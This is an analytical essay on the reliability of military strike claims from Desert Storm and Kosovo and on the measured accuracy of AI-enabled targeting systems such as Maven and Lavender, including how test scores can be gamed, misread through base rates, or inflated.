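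The Pentagon did not dispute the conclusions of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), an unclassified summary released a year before the full version, and partly agreed with its recommendations. It said in its comments that new weapons and studies already under way would correct the shortcomings.

The Air Force's supporters were angrier. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud*, the Air Force Association objected that GAO's summary gave the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs were no better than older, cheaper weapons. GAO had written that it was inappropriate to describe costlier aircraft as generally more capable. The objection is a legitimate argument about what to buy, since an F-117 could attack heavily defended targets that other aircraft had to avoid, but it does not bear on whether the 80 percent figure was correct.

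### Tanks in Kosovo

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Most of the Serbian army's tanks and guns there were scattered in small groups, and NATO had no ground troops to drive them into the open.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* reports that on 10 June, as the bombing ended, the Pentagon announced that NATO aircraft had destroyed 122 tanks (41 percent of the total), 222 armored personnel carriers, and 454 artillery pieces and mortars. That would mean the Serbs started with about 300 tanks.

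A team from the American and other NATO air forces then spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. Before it left, pilots described the vehicles they had attacked. On 16 September General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, published lower figures based partly on the team's work. The figures covered vehicles that NATO had "struck," meaning destroyed or damaged. A British minister told Parliament (Hansard 2000) that the figure of 93 for tanks also included self-propelled guns, which run on tracks and can look like tanks from the air.

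| | Claimed destroyed, June 1999 | Struck, September 1999 | Verifiably destroyed, according to *Newsweek* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 122 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 14 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 222 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 454 | 389 | 20 |

The new wording made the correction look smaller than it was. Clark's total of 93 tanks was 24 percent lower than the June figure, but it now included damaged vehicles and self-propelled guns. Investigators had found physical evidence for only 26 of the 93. The count of the other 67 relied on "multiple sources," such as tracks on the ground, according to The Independent. Seventh Air Force's combined total had likewise hardly fallen in its 1971 recount.

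*Newsweek* published its much lower count in May 2000, after obtaining an internal Air Force report. The magazine wrote that the Air Force had suppressed the report, which listed 58 successful strikes where NATO had "confirmed" 744. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* said the story was wrong. A companion article, *True Blue*, argued that the document was a working draft from only one part of the inspection effort.

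Ten days after the date on *Newsweek*'s cover, the minister told Parliament that the 26 vehicles with physical evidence of destruction were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. *Newsweek* had also reported 14 tanks, so the dispute over tanks seems to have been mainly about whether to count a strike when nobody had found a wreck.

There was a good case for counting some strikes that left no wreck. Serbian forces could tow or drive damaged vehicles away when they left Kosovo in June, so inspectors who arrived later would have found only tracks. But a tank that could be driven home, or repaired there, was not destroyed. Evidence from several sources can also be weaker than it seems if a pilot's report, a cockpit video and an intelligence summary all come from the same attack.

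Counting the tanks that left Kosovo would distinguish between the estimates better than searching for wrecks. If the Serbs had about 300 tanks, fewer than 180 should have left if they lost 122, compared with about 286 if they lost only 14. Analysts used the same method when they compared trucks entering and leaving Laos, but a few roads out of Kosovo would be much easier to watch in daylight.

Decoys explain part of the overcount. In an article for NDU Press (2019), a NATO pilot who had flown over Kosovo recalled that the Serbs put out more of them as the war went on. *Newsweek* reported that the bombing had blown up hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys. A guided bomb that destroys a dummy tank hits what the pilot aimed at, and the cockpit video shows a direct hit. Better guidance would not prevent this error, because the pilot misidentifies the target before releasing the bomb. The tape recorders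 that could imitate truck engines in Laos exploited the same weakness in the sensors.

About 2,000 strike missions over Kosovo ended in an attack. By Clark's figures, NATO struck a vehicle or gun about once in every three of these missions, while by *Newsweek*'s it destroyed one about once in every 38.

Clark answered his critics by saying that the conflict had ended on NATO's terms, with Serbian forces out of Kosovo. Stephen Aubin, who wrote the magazine's rebuttal, also argued that the number of tanks mattered little because several pressures together had brought victory. In an exchange of letters with Aubin, *Newsweek*'s John Barry replied that if aircraft were poor at finding scattered vehicles, the Air Force should admit it and either improve or avoid such battles. Aubin may be right about why Serbia gave in, but Barry's point is stronger for judging the weapons, because a good outcome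 is weak evidence that they worked. The same was true when General Momyer relied on the quiet spring of 1971.

### What inspection and auditing changed

Inspectors made the largest difference where they arrived quickly. Israel investigated each Scud attack soon after it happened, and most of the missiles aimed at Tel Aviv fell in or near a built-up area. The searches in Saudi Arabia were slow and incomplete. Yet the Army's final assessment put the Patriot's success rate at 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. Crews in Israel operated the system differently, which may explain some of the gap, but incomplete searches would also have raised the Saudi rate. Israeli officials credited the Patriot with destroying at most one or two warheads in Israel.

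Published audits exposed overstated claims much sooner than in Vietnam, where Seventh Air Force had not corrected its official total for Commando Hunt V even after its own recount. Congress held a public hearing within 14 months of the Gulf War, and the Army withdrew its first assessment. NATO cut its figures for Kosovo after three months. Outsiders could also challenge the claims with television footage and leaked documents, which had not been available for the trail.

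The corrections still came after officials had used the claims. On 21 February 1991, during the war, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told senators that combat had proved the Patriot's effectiveness and argued for more spending on missile defense. Hildreth found that such views helped justify budget requests for Patriot improvements and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the larger program to defend against ballistic missiles. As late as 1999, the Pentagon's official success rate for the Patriot was still 59 percent.

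An audit also could not recover data that nobody had collected. Patriot batteries could carry recorders, but the Army generally operated without them, apparently because it feared they would make the system malfunction. The Israelis attached a few late in the war. The batteries in Saudi Arabia, where most of the engagements took place, had none, so an operator who wanted a record of a track had to press a button to print it while a Scud was incoming.

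## What is known about the accuracy of AI-enabled targeting in use?

AI-enabled targeting systems do much of the work that analysts at Nakhon Phanom did with printouts and headphones. Computer vision software marks objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite images. Other software combines those detections with radar tracks and written reports, then nominates and ranks targets, and a person decides whether to attack.

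The best documented of these systems is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts data from multiple sources on one screen. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus.

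There is little public evidence about how often AI-enabled targeting systems are right. It consists of a few recognition scores, which are old or disputed, and investigations of strikes that killed civilians.

### Maven's scores

The best-known figures appear in Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). They came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in exercises. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

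An exercise is a good place to test accuracy because the Army can know where its own tanks are. But the claim that Maven "correctly identified a tank 60 percent of the time" could describe either recall or precision. If it describes recall, Maven missed 40 of every 100 tanks on the range. If it describes precision, 40 of every 100 objects that Maven marked as tanks were something else, such as trucks, tractors or buses, and attacking one of those could kill civilians.

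Speed makes it even harder to compare software with people. Suppose an analyst checks 100 images an hour and labels 84 correctly, while software checks 10,000 and labels 6,000 correctly. The software produces far more correct labels, but also 4,000 wrong ones. Whether the extra speed is worth the errors depends on how many of them people catch before a strike.

Older versions were less accurate. The first generation of models, which the military fielded from December 2017, detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, relays these figures from Manson's later book, *Project Maven*.

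These figures are out of date because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the version in use against Iran also relies on large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. That version presumably recognizes tanks better than the one the Army tested, but no comparable score appears to be public, so nobody outside the military and its contractors can say how much better.

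Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that average human performance is the wrong standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. For example, an officer who knew only Maven's 60 percent average would greatly overestimate its accuracy in snow. But a commander choosing between the software and an analyst would still find it very useful to know the analysts' accuracy in snow, which probably fell too.

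### Lavender's 90 percent

The most quoted accuracy figure in this field is for software that identifies people. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described software called Lavender that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

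According to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

The staff sampled only people whom the software had marked, so the figure estimated precision and did not measure how many militants Lavender missed. A random sample was the right method, and several hundred people were enough. With a sample of 300, chance would move the result by only about three percentage points either way.

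The ground truth was much weaker because the staff compared Lavender's ratings with what Israeli intelligence already believed about each person. Some of that information may have been the same phone and surveillance data that Lavender used. Nobody outside the army repeated the check.

"Affiliated with Hamas" could also be defined broadly in a territory that Hamas governed. Abraham's sources said that when the army used a broader definition of an operative, the software began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. They also said that it sometimes flagged people who had the same name or nickname as a militant, or a phone that a militant once used. The 90 percent figure applied to the definition and cutoff score in use at the time of the check. If the army later lowered the cutoff to get more names, precision would probably have fallen, just as it would have at Nakhon Phanom if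 analysts had accepted weaker signals as trucks.

Even if the 90 percent accuracy figure is correct, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. Officers told Abraham that they often spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. That check could catch the error if a woman was carrying a militant's old phone, but not if his brother was.

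The figure also did not measure whether the person was where the bomb fell. If 90 percent of the marked people were militants, and a hypothetical 80 percent of those were at home when the bomb hit, only 72 percent of strikes would have reached a militant. None of these percentages counts the person's relatives or neighbors.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently examine whether each target is lawful. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The army and the officers disagree mainly about how much people relied on the software. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one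 could settle this, but the army has not published them.

### Two strikes in which Maven took part

Recognition scores don't measure what happens after detection. Shabibi describes a strike that ended in disaster even though the detection was correct. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in northern Syria. Most of the aircraft overhead were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

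Barakat, a 35-year-old farm laborer, was riding home in the vehicle after working at an olive press. The attack killed two of his friends, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven's detection at Barisha would have counted as a success in an object-detection test, because it marked a vehicle and there was a vehicle. But it did not determine who the men inside were. Many commanders, with or without AI, would have seen a vehicle moving about 300 meters from a raid on the world's most wanted man as dangerous. Without Maven, however, they apparently would not have seen the vehicle at all, so better recall gave the commander another chance to make a mistake.

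It can be hard to find out whether AI was used in a strike at all. In early February 2024, American airstrikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify that night's targets (Newswav, *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*). Yet when reporters investigated al-Rawi's death, the command said it "did not know" whether AI had been used (The Independent, *'We want to use it for everything'*, 2026).

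Central Command cannot calculate Maven's precision in combat, even for internal use, unless it records which targets the software proposed. If it does keep such a record, the answer to the reporters was wrong. Seventh Air Force could at least estimate how many trucks its crews had claimed after a sensor advisory.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, tried to get around this problem by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven at Baledogle, a Somali airbase, in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars's strike records, which go back to 2007, to compare the two years before that month with the two years after. The article appeared on 18 November 2026 in partnership with The Intercept, an American news site. The last row below is calculated from the published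 counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The other 19 deaths came from strikes being deadlier on average.

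The increase in harm per strike, from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could also be due to chance. If the chance of harming a civilian had been the same in both periods, a difference at least this large would appear roughly one time in four.

A more serious problem is that other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software.

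The looser rules applied for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period, so that period includes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be fairer to compare strikes from those eight months with strikes from 2018, because the rules would be roughly the same. That comparison would include fewer strikes, though, so chance would affect the result more.

The list of strikes also has weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, it includes attacks that the CIA may have carried out but neither confirms nor denies. It can also include other countries' strikes, so New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* advises caution, although it calls the data an important source.

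The military has not disclosed which of the 153 strikes used Maven. If Maven helped with 140 of them, the before-and-after comparison offers some evidence about its effect, but if it helped with only ten, the comparison almost entirely reflects the rules. Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without this information. But he is right that these figures provide no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduces civilian harm.

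Maven's developers had some reason to expect it to do better in Somalia than elsewhere, because they first trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The poor early scores came from terrain that was new to the algorithms. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that it started in Somalia because the country was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

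Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and protecting civilians, but gave no figure. The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

The military's earlier statements about Somalia are hard to reconcile with Airwars' count. In February 2020, Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties (The Intercept, 2020). Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone that alleged American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command had evidently looked into these cases and accepted none of them.

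After a strike near the Somali town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, U.S. Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, according to The Intercept (2019). A later investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023) found that the Americans watching the video had mistaken the two for one man. Maven had been in Somalia for four months by the time of the strike, but whether it played any part is unknown. If it played none, the strike shows that people make this kind of mistake unaided, so judging the software also requires knowing the human error rate.

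Neither Africa Command's count nor Airwars's is ground truth. Africa Command mostly judged from the air, and Airwars relied on local reports, which al-Shabaab, the armed group that controls much of the countryside, can influence. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so the two counts can't be compared for strikes since then.

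### The pace of the war on Iran

The United States used Maven on a far larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command announced that it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's (2026) *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary attributes almost all of 13,500 strikes to Maven.

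Officials presented the software mainly as a way to work faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped commanders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." He gave no figure for how many of those decisions had been right.

The pace alone does not prove that AI was responsible. Manson, who has separately reported that the command used Maven, said that 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI." Planners normally prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance. In 1991 the coalition flew an average of about 930 attack sorties a day for six weeks without any such software, though a sortie is not the same as a target.

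Central Command's count of 13,000 targets struck measures its own activity, and the public has no independent figure for how many of them were what the planners thought they were. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning. Iran's continued attacks are better evidence for his view than for any conclusion about Maven's accuracy, since a campaign can hit every target correctly and still choose targets that matter little.

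### The school in Minab

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which has had much closer attention than the day's other targets. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in March UN and Iranian officials put it at 168 or more. In July it was still the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

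The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the missile struck. If planners were using a description of the base from before the wall was built, they would have taken the school for part of the base.

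Press reports citing American officials have confirmed that the United States carried out the strike. O'Connor summarizes the reports' three explanations as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly added a fourth, cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) singles out AI in its headline, but the article describes it as one of several contributing causes.

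These explanations can all be true at once. Outdated intelligence would explain how the school got onto the list, and the other three would explain why nobody took it off. An ignored warning would mean that the military had the right information and failed to use it. Over-reliance on AI could mean that an officer saw the building marked as a target on Maven's screen and took this as confirmation from a second source, when the software was only displaying the same old record.

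Former officials whom O'Connor cites think the AI systems in this war largely performed their tasks as programmed. For Minab, this may be correct in a narrow sense. If someone gave Maven a record that was nine years out of date and Maven displayed it unchanged, the software worked as designed. But a system that combines satellite images with other data might also be expected to detect a wall that Amnesty's analysts could see. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether anyone used Maven to look for it.

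Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. The American warship *Vincennes*'s downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 supports his view that such errors don't require AI. It killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

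The Minab strike is a poor basis for estimating Maven's error rate because less visible mistakes may not have been counted. People learned about this one because it killed a great many children in a town where others could film the graves. If a missile had destroyed an empty warehouse because of an equally old record, the warehouse would have been counted as a target struck. The list would have been 99.9 percent correct only if Minab had been the one wrong target among the first 1,000.

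American personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school, so the military had ground truth about this strike, but the public has waited much longer for the findings. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relayed a CNN report. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

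In October, Bloomberg reported that the Minab school report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it as of 26 November.

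## How can a test of AI targeting be gamed, misread or inflated?

As long as findings like the Minab report stay secret, buyers and legislators have to judge AI-enabled targeting largely by test scores and the totals that armed forces publish. These figures can mislead even when the people who produced them were honest, as the gunship crews of 1971 apparently were.

### Gaming a test

An easy way to get a high score is to choose easy test scenes. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested software that recognizes vehicles in radar images on MSTAR, a public collection showing ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks name the right type about 99 percent of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) checked how much of that score came from the vehicles by blanking out the middle of every image, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground, and training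 and testing a network on the frames. The network still named the right type 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The background revealed the answer because the training and test images shared the same clutter. A newer collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings, but its standard test divides the images at random, so the same settings appear in training and testing. On that test, a network that saw only the background scored 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Shaya then trained a network on two simple settings and tested it on complete images from three cluttered ones. It scored 96.8 percent on the settings it had trained on and 22.8 percent on the new ones.

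A developer who follows the standard procedure gets the higher score without cheating. But a developer trying to win a contract can also pick whichever test makes the system look best, and a buyer who sees only the percentage can't tell whether that happened. The Air Force's Portatale trial of January 1970 had a similar weakness, because it used new sensor strings planted for it.

A tester can also choose the scoring rule after seeing the results. Suppose software marks 100 spots on a test range as tanks. Sixty are within 10 meters of a real tank, another 25 are within 50 meters, and 15 are nowhere near one. Precision is 60 percent if a mark must be within 10 meters to count, and 85 percent if it must be within 50. Either rule can be sensible, since 50 meters is close enough to send a drone for a look but not to aim a small bomb. A tester who chooses afterward will be tempted to report 85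 percent. The gunship rule of Commando Hunt V was just as generous, and Seventh Air Force's recount under a stricter rule removed a third of the trucks reported destroyed.

Testers may also be tempted to choose cutoff scores and model versions by their test results. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports tests of five saved versions of one model on images of military vehicles. The scores ranged from about 93 to 98 percent and averaged about 96. The paper cautions that the best version's score might not hold on new images, since a version chosen for its test score may owe part of that score to luck.

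Soldiers also have a reason to raise the score if their superiors reward them for it. Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus program gives units points for confirmed strikes. The points contest in the 25th Infantry Division worked in much the same way, although officials describe Ukraine's program as the only one of its kind in the world, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

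The program began as a trial in August 2024. A unit submits video of a strike, and if government analysts accept it, the unit earns points it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online market. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) states in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* that nearly 95 percent of the units that operate drones had joined by April 2026. Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the market's first year.

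Ukraine's rules on evidence are much stricter than those in Laos, where a crew's own report was enough. Each claim needs at least two videos, typically one from the attack drone as it closes in and one from a reconnaissance drone showing the result. Analysts in Kyiv then class the strike as a hit or as a destroyed target, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. In 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

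These checks have failed at least once. In December 2024 a brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units, and others fighting nearby objected. Yurii Butusov found in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had been very effective but had logged one dead soldier several times. It had also listed two four-man assault groups as killed when the video showed otherwise, and an undamaged armored vehicle as destroyed. The checkers in Kyiv missed these errors during a month when nobody was sure who supervised their work. A review took 300 points from the brigade, the value of seven or eight destroyed tanks at the 2025 rate, and the program began letting neighboring units see strike reports.

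Other distortions would not appear in any single video. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and attacked already disabled vehicles to earn points. The Air Force had found signs that AC-130 crews shelled derelict trucks, though those crews earned no points. Some units also keep intelligence from their neighbors, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). A drone commander quoted there blames a minority of selfish officers, but also describes two units that each insisted the other take credit for a disputed vehicle.

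The point values also steer crews toward particular targets. A Russian soldier was at first worth two or three points, depending on the account, and some crews chased armored vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. The government later raised the value to six and then 12. By early 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in the Ukrainian army, was arguing that points for infantry drew drones away from Russian supply lines farther back.

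Robert Brovdi, who commands the drone forces, replied that every corps commander asks him for strikes on infantry and that he has too few crews to do more, according to Gusiev in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. Infantry made up 39 percent of the targets his units hit, against a planned 30 percent. Either the points or the commanders' requests could explain the difference, since both push crews toward infantry.

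Hit totals are hard to read as a measure of accuracy. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), which notes that a hit does not necessarily mean a destroyed target. Neither figure includes the number of drones launched. If units launch 1,000 drones and hit 300 targets, then launch 3,000 and hit 600, the total doubles while the success rate falls from 30 to 20 percent.

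Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC that he can see motivation change when the point values change. On 4 December 2026 the ministry made shooting down a jet-powered attack drone worth five times as many points as shooting down an ordinary one. If crews report shooting down more jet-powered drones next year, they may have become better at it, or more crews may be trying.

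### Misreading a score

A single accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the software examines. Suppose 1 object in 100 is a real target, and the software is right 90 percent of the time on targets and non-targets alike. Among 10,000 objects there are 100 targets, and the software flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,900 objects, or 990. Only 90 of its 1,080 alerts, about 8 percent, are real targets.

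The general formula is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that the software flags. In every row of the table, r is 90 percent and f is 10 percent, so the software is "90 percent accurate" in each case.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
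|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

A developer who tests the software on equal numbers of tanks and trucks will get the result in the first row, while a commander searching a province will get results closer to the last two. When 1 object in 100 is a target, software that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate. At that base rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent for 90 percent of alerts to be real, while still catching 90 percent of the targets.

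The same arithmetic applies to Task Force Alpha's engine detectors. About half of their alerts were correct over truck parks where trucks could be heard in 6 percent of random checks. Over a park that held running trucks only 1 percent of the time, about 14 percent of an equally good detector's alerts would have been correct.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows how much less accurate a program with a good score can be under other conditions. The program searched stock-futures prices for sudden moves caused by official economic announcements, and its finds were checked against the official calendar. On days when the Federal Reserve was scheduled to announce a decision, all 126 finds were real. On first Fridays, when the government usually publishes job figures, 111 of 122 were real. On a much wider set of business days, few of which had an inflation announcement,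 only 109 of 596 were real.

An analyst who had checked the program only on the first two sets would have expected about 95 percent of its finds in the third to be real, but only 18 percent were. The formula predicted 17.7 percent. The same arithmetic applies to financial data and to tanks. Few military datasets come with an independent list of the right answers, as these financial data do.

The base rate can also change which of two systems is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1 image in 100 was AI-generated, 57 percent of the single detector's alerts would be correct, against 13 percent of the combination's, because the combination raised false alarms more than nine times as often. Lavender's 90 percent was already a share of the people flagged, so this calculation does not reduce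 it. That share would fall, however, if the army ran the same software on a group with a smaller proportion of militants.

Readers can also misread the confidence score that recognition software attaches to each answer. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which a program's scores were not well calibrated. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the Air Force trained the experimental program on images of a single surface-to-surface missile, taken from an oblique angle. It then gave the program images of several missiles, taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead.

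The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said, while its confidence stayed at about 90 percent. An officer who trusted the scores would have expected 10 errors in every 100 answers and got about 75. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He didn't say how many images were used, and the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at the same time, so the test doesn't show which change caused the errors. It does show that a confidence score can stay high after the conditions that justified it have changed. The Patriot's computer had a comparable fault, because it could record a probable kill from a burst much too far away to destroy a warhead.

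### Inflating a score

Scores rise when testers leave out the cases they cannot judge. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes. Video clearly shows 40 hits and 10 misses, and smoke or a lost signal hides the other 50.

| How the tester treats the 50 unclear strikes | Hits | Strikes counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Counts them all as misses | 40 | 100 | 40% |
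| Counts them all as hits | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Finds out later that 15 were hits | 55 | 100 | 55% |

The 80 percent is right only if the hidden strikes succeeded as often as the visible ones. They often won't have, because a burning tank is easier to see than a missile that fell into the trees. Such a figure can also be too low, as with the gunship hits in Laos whose explosions blinded the cameras. The Pentagon's 80 percent figure for the F-117 similarly left out strikes on which the pilot dropped no bomb.

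Ukraine's two-video rule deliberately excludes unclear cases. Shevko quotes a drone operator whose crews fly 10 to 15 kilometers behind Russian lines, where no second drone can film the result, so those missions earn nothing. The rule makes the total of confirmed strikes more trustworthy but probably too low. The accepted videos can't be used to estimate how often drones succeed, because nearly all of them show successes.

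Human approval can make a score look better confirmed than it is. If an officer approves all 1,080 alerts from the earlier example, a person has approved every target, but 92 percent of them are still wrong. An officer who judged each alert independently, and was right 90 percent of the time, would approve 81 of the 90 real targets and 99 of the 990 false ones, raising precision from 8 to 45 percent. That improvement depends on the officer having some evidence besides the picture and label that the software supplied.

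Experiments can partly measure how well officers resist a wrong suggestion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm than members of the public who had done the same experiment. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit on a survey that took about 12 minutes, under far less pressure than officers face during a night of strikes.

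Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. They think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted.

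When operators overrule the software, that doesn't prove the software was wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

People who label test images also make mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that reviewers generally missed more real cases when those cases were rare, and raised more false alarms when they were common. If reviewers miss a camouflaged launcher that the software also missed, the test will record the software as correct.

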